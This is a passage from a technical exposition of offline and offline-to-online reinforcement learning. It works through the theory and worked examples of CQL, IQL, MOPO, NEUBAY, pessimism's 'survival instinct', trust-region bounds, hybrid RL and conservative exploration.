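Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the value estimates themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate a policy $\pi$ by repeatedly solving

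$$\min_Q \; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target. The part multiplied by $\alpha$ pushes down the values of actions that the policy prefers and pushes up the values of recorded actions.

In a one-step problem, setting the derivative to zero gives each action's estimate as its average recorded reward minus $\alpha(\pi(a)/\hat\pi_\beta(a) - 1)$, where $\hat\pi_\beta(a)$ is the action's share of the data. Suppose two actions make up 90% and 10% of the records, the policy chooses them 10% and 90% of the time, and $\alpha = 0.05$. The rare action's estimate falls by 0.40, the common action's estimate rises by 0.04, and the policy's estimated value falls by 0.36. Individual estimates can therefore be too high even when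 the policy's average estimate is a valid lower bound.

The theorem extends this calculation to many steps. Write $D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\big(\pi(a|s)/\hat\pi_\beta(a|s) - 1\big)$, which is zero when the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. With high probability, for every state in the dataset,

$$\hat V^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t D(s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s_t)}}\Big].$$

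Here $n(s)$ is the number of records from state $s$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ depends on how noisy the environment is. The last term accounts for sampling error. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the middle term to outweigh it, the estimated value is a lower bound on the true value. The $\alpha$ needed grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour policy, because $D$ goes to zero.

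The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. To simplify the derivation, Kumar and colleagues also assume that every action appears in the data at every recorded state, which is impossible for a finite dataset when actions are continuous. They extend the result to linear functions, and to neural networks through the *neural tangent kernel*, a theory that treats a very wide network as nearly linear in its parameters during training.

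The practical version replaces the policy's average value with a soft maximum over all actions:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Conservative Q-learning lowers value estimates most for the actions that currently have the highest ones. Kumar and colleagues report final returns two to five times those of earlier methods on many tasks.

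The deduction in CQL depends on the ratio between the policy and the data, whereas the penalty of Jin and colleagues depends on the amount of data. A hundred times as many records in the same proportions would leave the 0.36 deduction unchanged unless someone lowered $\alpha$. Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce such excess pessimism in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by using targets that span several recorded steps. These targets move the estimates towards the behaviour policy's value, and Kim and Oh claim that the policy they learn performs at least as well as that policy.

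### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, removes unseen actions from the targets altogether. It trains a value function $V$ alongside the Q-function, using only recorded states and actions:

$$\min_V \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \min_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

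When $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to the good ones. If two actions worth 0 and 1 are equally common in the data, $V$ equals $\tau$, so $\tau = 0.9$ gives 0.9. In this way, $V$ approximates the best *recorded* action without a search over all actions. The policy then imitates the data with extra weight on actions that did better than $V$:

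$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log \pi(a|s)\Big].$$

IQL keeps extrapolation error from unseen actions out of its targets, but it does not directly penalise small samples. In the earlier eleven-armed bandit, every arm was in the data, and the luckiest worthless arm returned 1.80 on its only sample, while the good arm averaged 0.48 over 400. With $\beta = 3$, the resulting policy plays the good arm about eight times as often as the lucky one, but with $\beta = 10$ it plays the lucky arm more than a thousand times as often as the good one.

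### Penalising disagreement between learned models

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, first learns models that predict the next state and the reward. The policy then practises inside these models, with a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,U(s,a).$$

The aim is to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned models. One common choice of $U$ is the standard deviation of the predictions from an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) also uses this measure.

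Suppose five networks predict rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for an action. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so $\lambda = 2$ lowers the reward to 0.52. If all five predict 0.8 when the true reward is 0.2, the standard deviation is zero and no value of $\lambda$ produces a penalty.

### Where theory and practice part

Ensemble disagreement has only empirical support as an uncertainty quantifier. In one test on a simulated running robot, Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and prediction error. A correlation this high makes disagreement useful for identifying the less reliable predictions, but it does not bound the error of any one prediction. The policy will also tend to favor states and actions where the models agree on overly optimistic predictions.

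Users also have to set the strength of the penalty. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried four values of CQL's $\alpha$ on datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of records from simulated robots. For a one-legged hopping robot, the best value was 0.1 with data from random actions, 1 with data from a partly trained policy, and 10 with data from that policy's whole training history. For a running robot with a mixture of mediocre and expert data, it was 100. The theorem holds when $\alpha$ is large enough, but the threshold contains constants that the user doesn't know.

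Choosing a setting by its results requires knowing the policy's true value, which a fixed dataset does not provide. Ni and colleagues report that they followed common practice and tuned their settings by running policies in the true environment, and Li and colleagues did the same. The benchmark scores therefore relied on some online feedback, even though none of it went into the training data. A hospital or factory that chose offline training to avoid trying out unproven policies could not tune its settings this way. CQL's own value estimate cannot replace the true value, because it is a lower bound only if $\alpha$ is already right.

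Other settings matter as well. When Fujimoto and Gu removed some of CQL's less prominent changes to its underlying algorithm, such as a different network size and an initial period of pure imitation, performance dropped sharply on many tasks. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) improved TD3+BC by adding several recent design choices, and it also stresses the importance of seemingly minor choices.

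Fujimoto and Gu found that offline-trained policies can perform well on average but badly in individual episodes. They compared the worst of ten test episodes with the average and found far more variation in these policies than in policies trained online with TD3. Results also depended on when training stopped. Their own algorithm had the same problem, even though its policy always takes the same action in a given state. They suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states missing from the data, and they question whether such methods are ready for safety-critical use.

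### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested whether pessimistic algorithms that succeed on a benchmark learned what to do from the rewards. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, including CQL and IQL.

Some of the clearest results came from ATAC, an algorithm that trains its policy against a deliberately pessimistic value estimate. The table gives its average scores on the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "replay" data from that policy's training history, and "medium-expert" data from a mix of mediocre and expert behaviour.

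| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Running robot, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | (never falls) | 46.4 | 41.0 |

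The true reward for the hopper includes a bonus for staying upright, so the negated reward penalizes staying upright. The policy trained on the negated reward still stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the data.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct": pessimism favours policies that can remain within the data for a long time. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls. If the algorithm assumes the worst about whatever lies beyond a recording, a long recording looks better than a short one, whatever its reward labels. Suppose every recorded reward is 0, the algorithm assumes −1 for each step after the data run out, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A path that leaves the data after 50 steps has an estimated value of about −60, while one that leaves after 500 steps has a value of about −0.7. The algorithm therefore chooses the longer path, which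 is usually the better one for a hopper.

Their theorem states when this works. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the dataset, which may be wrong, and let $c_\mu(s,a)$ equal 1 if the data could never contain $(s,a)$ and 0 otherwise. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c_\mu} \le 0,$$

so it maximises the recorded reward while staying within the data. The proof considers every reward function that agrees with the labels on the data but differs elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under all of them, including one that imposes a large fine for leaving the data.

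Good behaviour then depends on a property of the dataset that Li and colleagues call *positive bias*. The dataset has this property if, for any wrong reward in a given class, every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem loses at most about $\varepsilon$ of true value compared with the best policy. The learned policy's shortfall is then at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The discounted chance of leaving the data shrinks in the same way. The proof also requires the data to cover the best policy, and it ignores the difficulty of finding a good policy by training a network. The proof applies to ATAC, MOPO and several other algorithms, but Li and colleagues tested CQL and IQL without proving the result for them.

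The earlier faulty-sensor example had no such bias. Both arms had plenty of data, so a policy could stay within the data and still play the worthless arm.

Two details of the experiments weaken the claim that the reward hardly mattered. Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each set of wrong rewards, using the true score, which someone with only the wrong reward would not have. They also deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data before training on wrong rewards, because otherwise a policy could stay within the data by falling. The deletion made little difference to ATAC but a great deal to CQL. On the walker's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with the original dataset but only 2.1 with the true rewards and the falls deleted, so its score of 2.0 with zero rewards is not evidence that it was sensitive to the reward.

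### When the data supply the good behaviour

A high score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that an algorithm can learn from rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. They also propose estimating positive bias from the resulting scores. That estimate requires the true return, so a developer cannot check the theorem's main condition from the dataset alone.

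Which data is good also depends on where the good behaviour comes from. Wider coverage lets a pessimistic algorithm compete with more policies when the reward is right, but it also gives the algorithm more ways to behave badly while staying within the data. In the table, the hopper's replay data gave the best score under the true reward and a much worse one under the negated reward. On the running robot's data, where every episode has the same length, the wrong-reward policies did worse than plain imitation.

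People who collect data can sometimes bias it usefully on purpose, for example by stopping a robot before it does damage. Li and colleagues tried a version of this on 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets by deleting every record with a safety cost and running ATAC on the rest. By their published figures, the policy stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets and exceeded it on seven, in one case by a factor of almost six. The best specialised safety method for each dataset stayed within the limit on seven. Deleting unsafe records is therefore competitive with specialised methods, but these results do not support relying on it alone. The theorem requires a safe policy that can stay within the remaining records, and after deletion there may be no such policy.

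The same mechanism can preserve bad behaviour. If the records contain a social bias, pessimism will tend to keep the policy close to that bias, and Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the rewards may not correct it. They also point out that online training lacks the protection pessimism provides. A policy that explores can leave the data, so the reward must also rank behaviour correctly outside the data.

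### Training without an explicit penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether offline training needs explicit pessimism. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment and optimizes the policy's average return across them. A pessimistic method would instead optimize its return in the worst plausible model. The NEUBAY policy has a memory, so it can try an action with an uncertain outcome and adjust if the result is poor.

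They illustrate the difference with a bandit in which one arm gives a reward half the time and the other never appears in the data. A large enough penalty makes a policy play the known arm forever, which yields about 50 rewards in 100 plays. Another policy might try the unknown arm five times and then play the better arm for the remaining 95. It would collect about 90 rewards if the unknown arm gives a reward 90% of the time, and about 48 if it does so 10% of the time. This calculation assumes that a bad trial loses only the reward, which would not be true of a trial that breaks a robot.

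Without a penalty, something else has to control overestimation. Ni and colleagues use long simulated runs, called *rollouts*. After $H$ simulated steps, the target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat h_{t+H},\pi(\hat h_{t+H})),$$

where $\hat h$ is the history so far. Only the last term bootstraps. If it is too high by 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, it raises the target by 9.5 after five steps but by only 0.8 after 256. The disadvantage is that errors in the simulated states build up, so NEUBAY ends a rollout when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

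NEUBAY averaged 80.1 with its normal stopping rule on the 12 D4RL datasets for walking, hopping and running robots. When rollouts ended earlier, at a threshold low enough to exclude the most uncertain tenth of the data, the average fell to 22.5 and the value estimates became much too high. Published averages on the same datasets were 61.6 for CQL, 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. NEUBAY was further behind on other benchmarks, scoring 28.8 against 64.9 on a set of maze tasks. It set new best averages on seven of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

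The method Ni and colleagues tested did best with poor or moderately varied data. On 15 datasets with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage, it was among the best methods on only three. Adding a penalty raised its score on the hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, but even a small penalty ruined its performance in the mazes. These results are good evidence that high scores don't always require explicit pessimism, but they don't show that one method is better in every case.

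NEUBAY is still cautious about uncertain predictions, since it stops simulating when its models disagree. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a companion blog post, argues that this is not pessimism, because the algorithm keeps the estimated value at the stopping point instead of replacing it with zero. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the estimate with no deduction for error. For any policy, the average return across a set of models is at least as high as the return in the worst of them, so the average cannot serve as a lower bound in the way the worst-case return can. If two equally likely models predict returns of 1 and −0.8, the average is 0.1, and the true return may still be −0.8. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical settings.

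## Why the bound weakens once the policy is updated

An online update replaces the policy that Jin and colleagues' lower bound applies to. How much of the bound still holds depends partly on whether the task has one step or many.

### One step: still true, but soon useless

In the eleven-armed bandit, the penalties hold for all arms at once with a probability of about 97%. A policy's value is a weighted average of the arms' means, so the same penalties give a lower bound for every policy:

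$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_a \pi(a)\big(\hat\mu(a) - \Gamma(a)\big),$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the arm's average in the data and $\Gamma(a) = 3/\sqrt{N(a)}$. The inequality holds even for a policy that someone picks after looking at the data, so it also holds after an update.

Suppose that the good arm averages 0.5 over its 400 samples, and that one worthless arm returned 1.5 on its only sample. Their lower limits are 0.35 and −1.5, so the pessimistic policy always plays the good arm. If an update then moves a share $w$ of the plays to the lucky arm, the guaranteed value becomes

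$$0.35(1-w) - 1.5w = 0.35 - 1.85w.$$

| Share of plays on the lucky arm | Guaranteed value | True value | Estimate without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | −1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

At $w = 0.19$ the guarantee has fallen to zero, the value of a policy that plays only worthless arms, although the true value is still about 0.4. The coverage ratio has risen from 1.025 to about 78 because only one of the 410 records came from the lucky arm.

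A larger penalty makes the bound more likely to be correct, but the guarantee disappears after a smaller change to the policy. With $6/\sqrt{N}$ in place of $3/\sqrt{N}$, the two lower limits are 0.20 and −4.5, and the guaranteed value reaches zero at $w = 0.04$.

### Many steps: a bound on fitted values

When there are several steps, the uncertainty quantifier bounds the error in one-step targets for every state and action, but only for targets computed from the value functions $\hat V_{h+1}$ that the algorithm fitted. The updated policy has its own value functions, and the definition does not bound the error in targets computed from those.

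The identities behind the offline theorem still give a relation for an updated policy $\pi'$, because they hold with any policy in place of the best one. When the quantifier is valid,

$$V_1^{\pi'} \ge \hat V_1 - \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi_h) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\pi'_h)\big].$$

Each term in the sum is the estimated value that $\pi'$ loses by acting differently from the offline policy at a state it reaches. If an updated 20-step grasping policy loses at most 0.02 at any state, the guarantee falls by at most 0.4. Without such a limit, the sum depends on how often $\pi'$ visits each state, which we may not be able to estimate from the offline data. We could measure this by running the updated policy, but we would then also measure its return directly and no longer need the bound.

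Some methods do bound every candidate policy at once. Uehara and Sun's, for example, scores each policy by its lowest return under any plausible model. After an update, that lowest return must be computed for the new policy. If the real model is among the plausible ones, this is a correct bound, but as in the bandit it may be very low.

### Updates on the true reward and on a frozen proxy

New experience can restore the guarantee if it includes the true reward. Suppose each further play of the lucky arm returns a reward near its true mean of 0. After three more plays, the arm's average will typically have fallen from 1.5 to about 0.38, below the good arm's 0.5, so even a greedy learner will switch back. The learner loses about 1.5 units of reward during this detour, though noise can make it longer or shorter. After 100 samples, the lucky arm's average is close to 0.015 and its penalty is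 0.3. The guaranteed value of a mixed policy is then about $0.35 - 0.635w$, which stays positive until $w$ reaches 0.55.

The learner chose those plays in response to earlier results, so the samples are not independent. The compliance condition of Jin and colleagues allows this, but the penalty must be valid for data gathered this way. *Non-adaptive Online Finetuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the correction for a bandit, which adds a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of samples.

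Now suppose a frozen proxy, such as a reward model fitted once and never refit, scores the plays and gives the lucky arm 1.5 every time. The policy's proxy value is then $0.5 + w$, which rises with $w$, so the optimiser moves all the weight to the lucky arm and the true value falls to 0.

More data make this worse. After a thousand plays that each return 1.5, the penalty shrinks to 0.09 and the arm's pessimistic estimate rises from −1.5 to 1.41. Under the same rule that excluded it offline, the arm now scores about four times as high as the good one, whose pessimistic estimate is 0.35. Checking the proxy before the update would not have helped either. The offline policy played only the good arm, on which the proxy is accurate, so the average gap between proxy and true reward was zero. After the update, the gap is $1.5w$.

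Many real updates fall between these two cases. If people rate a language model's new responses and developers refit the reward model on those ratings, the reward model's error on the new responses can shrink. But a verifier that accepts a certain kind of wrong answer will keep accepting it however often the policy gives it.

When the reward is accurate, a developer can rebuild the guarantee from the old and new data together. Huang and colleagues study a setting in which one fixed policy collects a single batch of online data. They then run ARMOR, an existing pessimistic method, on everything collected so far. It chooses

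$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}(D)} \big[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big],$$

where $\mathcal{M}(D)$ is the set of models consistent with the data and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy learned offline. Choosing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ itself gives a result of exactly 0, so the maximum cannot be negative. If the true model is in the set, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy is therefore no worse than the offline one.

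In the running bandit example, this rule switches from the good arm only to an arm whose lower limit is above the good arm's upper limit of 0.65. An arm that averages 0.9 would need more than 144 samples to qualify. Huang and colleagues also prove that the improvement anyone can guarantee in advance may be close to zero, whichever policy collects the new data. This happens when the offline data don't rule out that the offline policy is already the best. They suggest excluding models in which it is the best when planning the data collection, which allows them to promise a larger improvement but with a lower probability. Their guarantee applies only to the final policy, so the policy that collects the online data may do worse than the offline one.

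### How much one update can lose

Developers who cannot rebuild the guarantee after every update can try to limit what each update loses. The standard tool compares two policies through the *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, begin with an identity from Kakade and Langford, often called the performance-difference lemma:

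$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The average runs over the states that the *new* policy visits, but before the update the learner has only seen the states that the old one visits. Schulman and colleagues therefore use a substitute, $L_\pi(\pi')$, which takes the new policy's actions but the old policy's states. They prove that

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

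Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any state. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. A value of 0.01 means the update moved one percentage point of probability from some actions to others.

One of the two proofs of the bound pairs the old and new policies so that they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the chance that they have differed at least once can reach 63% after 100 steps. Once they differ, the states the old policy visits may be a poor guide to the states the new policy visits.

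Let $\gamma$ be 0.99, let rewards lie between 0 and 1 so that the largest possible value is 100, and let advantages be at most 1 in size. For an update with $\alpha = 0.01$, the subtracted term is

$$\frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99}{0.01^2} \times 0.01^2 = 3.96.$$

If an update leaves the substitute unchanged, the bound still allows the true value to fall by 3.96. Over 25 such updates, the allowed loss adds up to 99, almost the whole range. An offline guarantee of 60 would shrink to 0.6 after 15 updates. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the allowed loss would be only 0.036 per update out of a maximum value of 10, so most of the weakness comes from the long horizon.

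An update usually raises the surrogate objective, but with a step size of $\alpha = 0.01$ it cannot raise it enough for the bound to guarantee an improvement. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so moving 0.01 of the probability can add at most 0.02 per step, or 2 in total. The bound can guarantee an improvement only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.005. Even at the best step size, about half that, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.25 out of 100.

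Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty in their theory would make policy updates very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over states, and estimates the advantages from samples. The theorem assumes exact advantages and a limit at every state. They report that TRPO still tends to improve steadily, which suggests that the worst case is rare in their tasks.

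*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a worst-case bound for TRPO when only the average KL divergence is limited. The bound uses Pinsker's inequality, under which a KL divergence of $\delta$ nats allows a total variation distance of up to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Even a limit of 0.01 nats allows a distance of 0.07. If every state changed by that much, the bound of Schulman and colleagues would permit a loss of 198, twice the largest possible value.

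*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models, using the trust-region bound as the starting point for a family of training methods. When a whole response counts as one action and the prompts come from a fixed dataset, an update does not change which states the policy encounters. The discount factor is effectively zero, so the subtracted term vanishes and the substitute equals the true change in value. If each token is an action, early tokens affect later states, and the term returns.

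In either case, $J$ averages whatever reward the training uses. In the frozen-proxy bandit, a series of tiny updates could raise the proxy value from 0.5 to 1.5, with no update lowering it, while the true value fell to zero. The formula also doesn't generally give a stronger guarantee when the starting policy is cautious, because only $\epsilon$ depends on that policy, and pessimistic training does not generally make the policy's advantages smaller.

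### What mixing offline and online data can achieve

The trust-region analysis treats each update separately and does not use the offline dataset. Other theorists ask whether a learner with both offline knowledge and online access can find a good policy in fewer attempts.

For small problems with a table entry for every state and action, the answer is partly discouraging. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, give the learner a reference policy whose coverage ratio for the best policy is at most $C^*$, and allow it to run any policy it likes. One option is to collect data only with the reference policy and then apply a pessimistic offline method. For a small enough target shortfall $\varepsilon$, this takes on the order of $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, apart from logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps. Another is to ignore the reference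 policy and explore from scratch, which takes about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for $A$ actions. They prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S \min\{C^*, A\}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ten actions and a coverage ratio of 4, relying on the reference policy takes about 40% as many episodes as exploring from scratch. With a ratio of 40, the reference policy is not worth using. Combining the two approaches cannot improve on the better one by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof uses problems in which the reference policy chooses uniformly among the first $K = \min\{C^*,A\}$ actions and the best action is always one of them. The learner can discard the other actions but must still test all $K$.

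Mixing does help when the reference policy is good only for the early part of the task. Xie and colleagues use the reference policy to reach step $h_*$, explore the later steps online, and then learn the early steps pessimistically from the reference policy's data. Take a 20-step task with ten actions, in which the reference policy covers the first 18 steps with a ratio of 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their formula gives about 18% of the episodes that exploring from scratch would need. However, the theorem requires a target shortfall below about 0.0007, and at that accuracy the formula gives about 28 billion episodes per state, so the comparison is useful for judging growth rates but not for setting a practical budget. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) studies the same question for tabular problems and claims provable statistical benefits from the hybrid approach.

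For larger problems, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, propose a simple algorithm called Hy-Q. It repeats three operations:

1. Run the policy that is greedy for the current Q-function and record what happens.
2. Pool these records with all earlier online records and the offline dataset.
3. Fit a new Q-function to the pool by least squares.

Hy-Q uses neither a pessimism penalty nor an exploration bonus. Its guarantee comes from checking the Q-function against data collected by running its own greedy policy. If the Q-function has small one-step errors both on the offline data and on the states this policy visits, the policy performs about as well as any policy covered by the offline data. If the errors are large on the visited states, the next fit can correct them using the new data from those states.

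Song and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the first move leads either to state B, where every action earns 1, or to state C, where only one of two actions does. The dataset never includes C. Two candidate Q-functions fit the data equally well but differ on which action earns 1 in C, and both assign the same value to moving to C as to moving to B. Depending on how it breaks ties, a learner without pessimism may go to C and choose the wrong action. Observing the true reward on a single visit to C shows which Q-function is correct.

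Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall of Hy-Q compared with a covered policy $\pi^e$ is at most of order

$$\max\{C_{\pi^e},1\}\, V_{\max} \sqrt{dH^2 T \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)},$$

where $C_{\pi^e}$ measures how well small errors on the offline data carry over to $\pi^e$, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate Q-functions. The *bilinear rank* $d$ measures the complexity of the environment together with those functions. The result needs a low rank, offline data that cover a good policy, and a function class that satisfies realizability and completeness.

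The average shortfall per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, but the theorem does not guarantee performance in any individual round. Ignoring the other factors, it allows a total shortfall equivalent to 100 complete failures in 10,000 rounds.

The theorem also depends on keeping the offline data in use, so a developer who discards the dataset after the offline stage cannot rely on it. The proof controls one part of the error only because every fit gives those data a weight similar to that of the online records. Song and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of starting from an offline-trained model and then switching to online learning. If 100,000 offline records are kept in a growing store, they make up only 10% of it after 900,000 online steps, and the estimates may become wrong again on the states those records describe. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a fixed and substantial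 share of each training batch comes from the offline dataset.

Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, analyse single-step problems in which the expected reward is a linear function of an action's features. Their algorithm relies on the offline data in early rounds and explores more when the number of rounds is larger. They prove limits on its total loss relative to the best action, where the loss per round shrinks towards zero as online rounds accumulate, and relative to an offline reference, where the loss decreases as the offline dataset grows. The second limit is closer to what a cautious developer wants, because it shows that good offline data can reduce losses in the online phase. However, the result is for linear bandits with true rewards, and the paper does not extend it to tasks with many steps.

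### Exploring without falling far below a baseline

None of these results requires the policies to stay above a fixed standard throughout learning. Work on *conservative exploration* adds that requirement. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that, at every point in learning, the total expected reward of the policies run so far is at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what a baseline policy would have earned. (This $\alpha$ is a tolerance that the user sets, not a distance between policies.) When a task consists of separate episodes, the condition after $k$ episodes is

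$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_1^{\pi_j} \ge (1-\alpha)\,k\,V_1^{\pi_b}.$$

If the warehouse arm's baseline is the human operator's 60% success rate and $\alpha = 0.1$, the arm must average at least 0.54 successes per attempt. Each attempt that copies the operator adds 0.06 to the arm's margin above this limit, and an experimental attempt that might have no chance of success uses up 0.54. Nine ordinary attempts therefore allow one experiment. Because the limit applies to the running total, 900 ordinary attempts would also allow 100 failures in a row.

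Garcelon and colleagues considered stricter and looser versions of the condition. A stricter version compares actual rewards, but this is impossible to guarantee because even the best policy can have bad luck. A looser version compares long-run averages, which is too weak because a policy can earn much less than its long-run average in its first steps.

The algorithm proposes an optimistic policy, then estimates its reward pessimistically from all the data so far. If the pessimistic total would still satisfy the condition, it runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline and learns from that data too. Because the algorithm repeats this test before each new policy, the guarantee does not depend on a bound from an earlier stage.

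With high probability, the condition holds at every step. For tasks that run continuously, the total loss relative to the best policy grows as $\sqrt T$, as it would without the condition. The time spent following the baseline can also grow as $\sqrt T$, whereas in bandits it stays constant. When the task is split into separate episodes, the number that use the baseline grows only logarithmically.

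These results assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that the learner observes. For continuous tasks, the environment must also be *ergodic*, which here means that every policy can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. The results therefore don't cover irreversible damage, such as a robot breaking its gripper, however good the baseline is. The test would also fail with a frozen proxy, because the arm that always scores 1.5 would eventually pass it.

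The main version of the algorithm also assumes that the baseline's performance is known. This is reasonable for a policy that a company has run for years, but less so for one that has just been trained offline. A pessimistic estimate $\hat V_1$ gives a lower bound on the baseline's value, but the test also needs an upper bound. Garcelon and colleagues suggest estimating both and admit that this is very pessimistic. In the bandit, the good arm's value lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ each play of the baseline would count as 0.35 towards a requirement of $0.9 \times 0.65 = 0.585$. The learner would need about 13,000 samples of the good arm before playing it added anything to the budget.

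Garcelon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inventory problem in which a manager orders stock each month. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, their algorithm met the condition at every tolerance they tried. Without the test, the same algorithm violated the condition a significant share of the time during the first 15,000 steps, especially when the tolerance was small.

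Later work changes some of these conditions. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires that the expected reward in *every* episode be not much worse than the baseline's, so the learner can no longer use earlier ordinary episodes to offset bad ones. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) extends the approach to algorithms that do not build a model of the environment. It estimates a new policy's value from data that other policies collected, which requires a baseline that explores enough on its own. A policy trained to avoid whatever its data cover poorly may not explore enough.

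## What happens to performance when online updates begin

The bounds in the previous section allow an updated policy to do much worse than the policy it replaces. In simulated control tasks, performance often falls soon after online updates begin and recovers only after a lot more experience. One cause of the drop is the pessimism that protected the policy during offline training.

### How a good policy is unlearned

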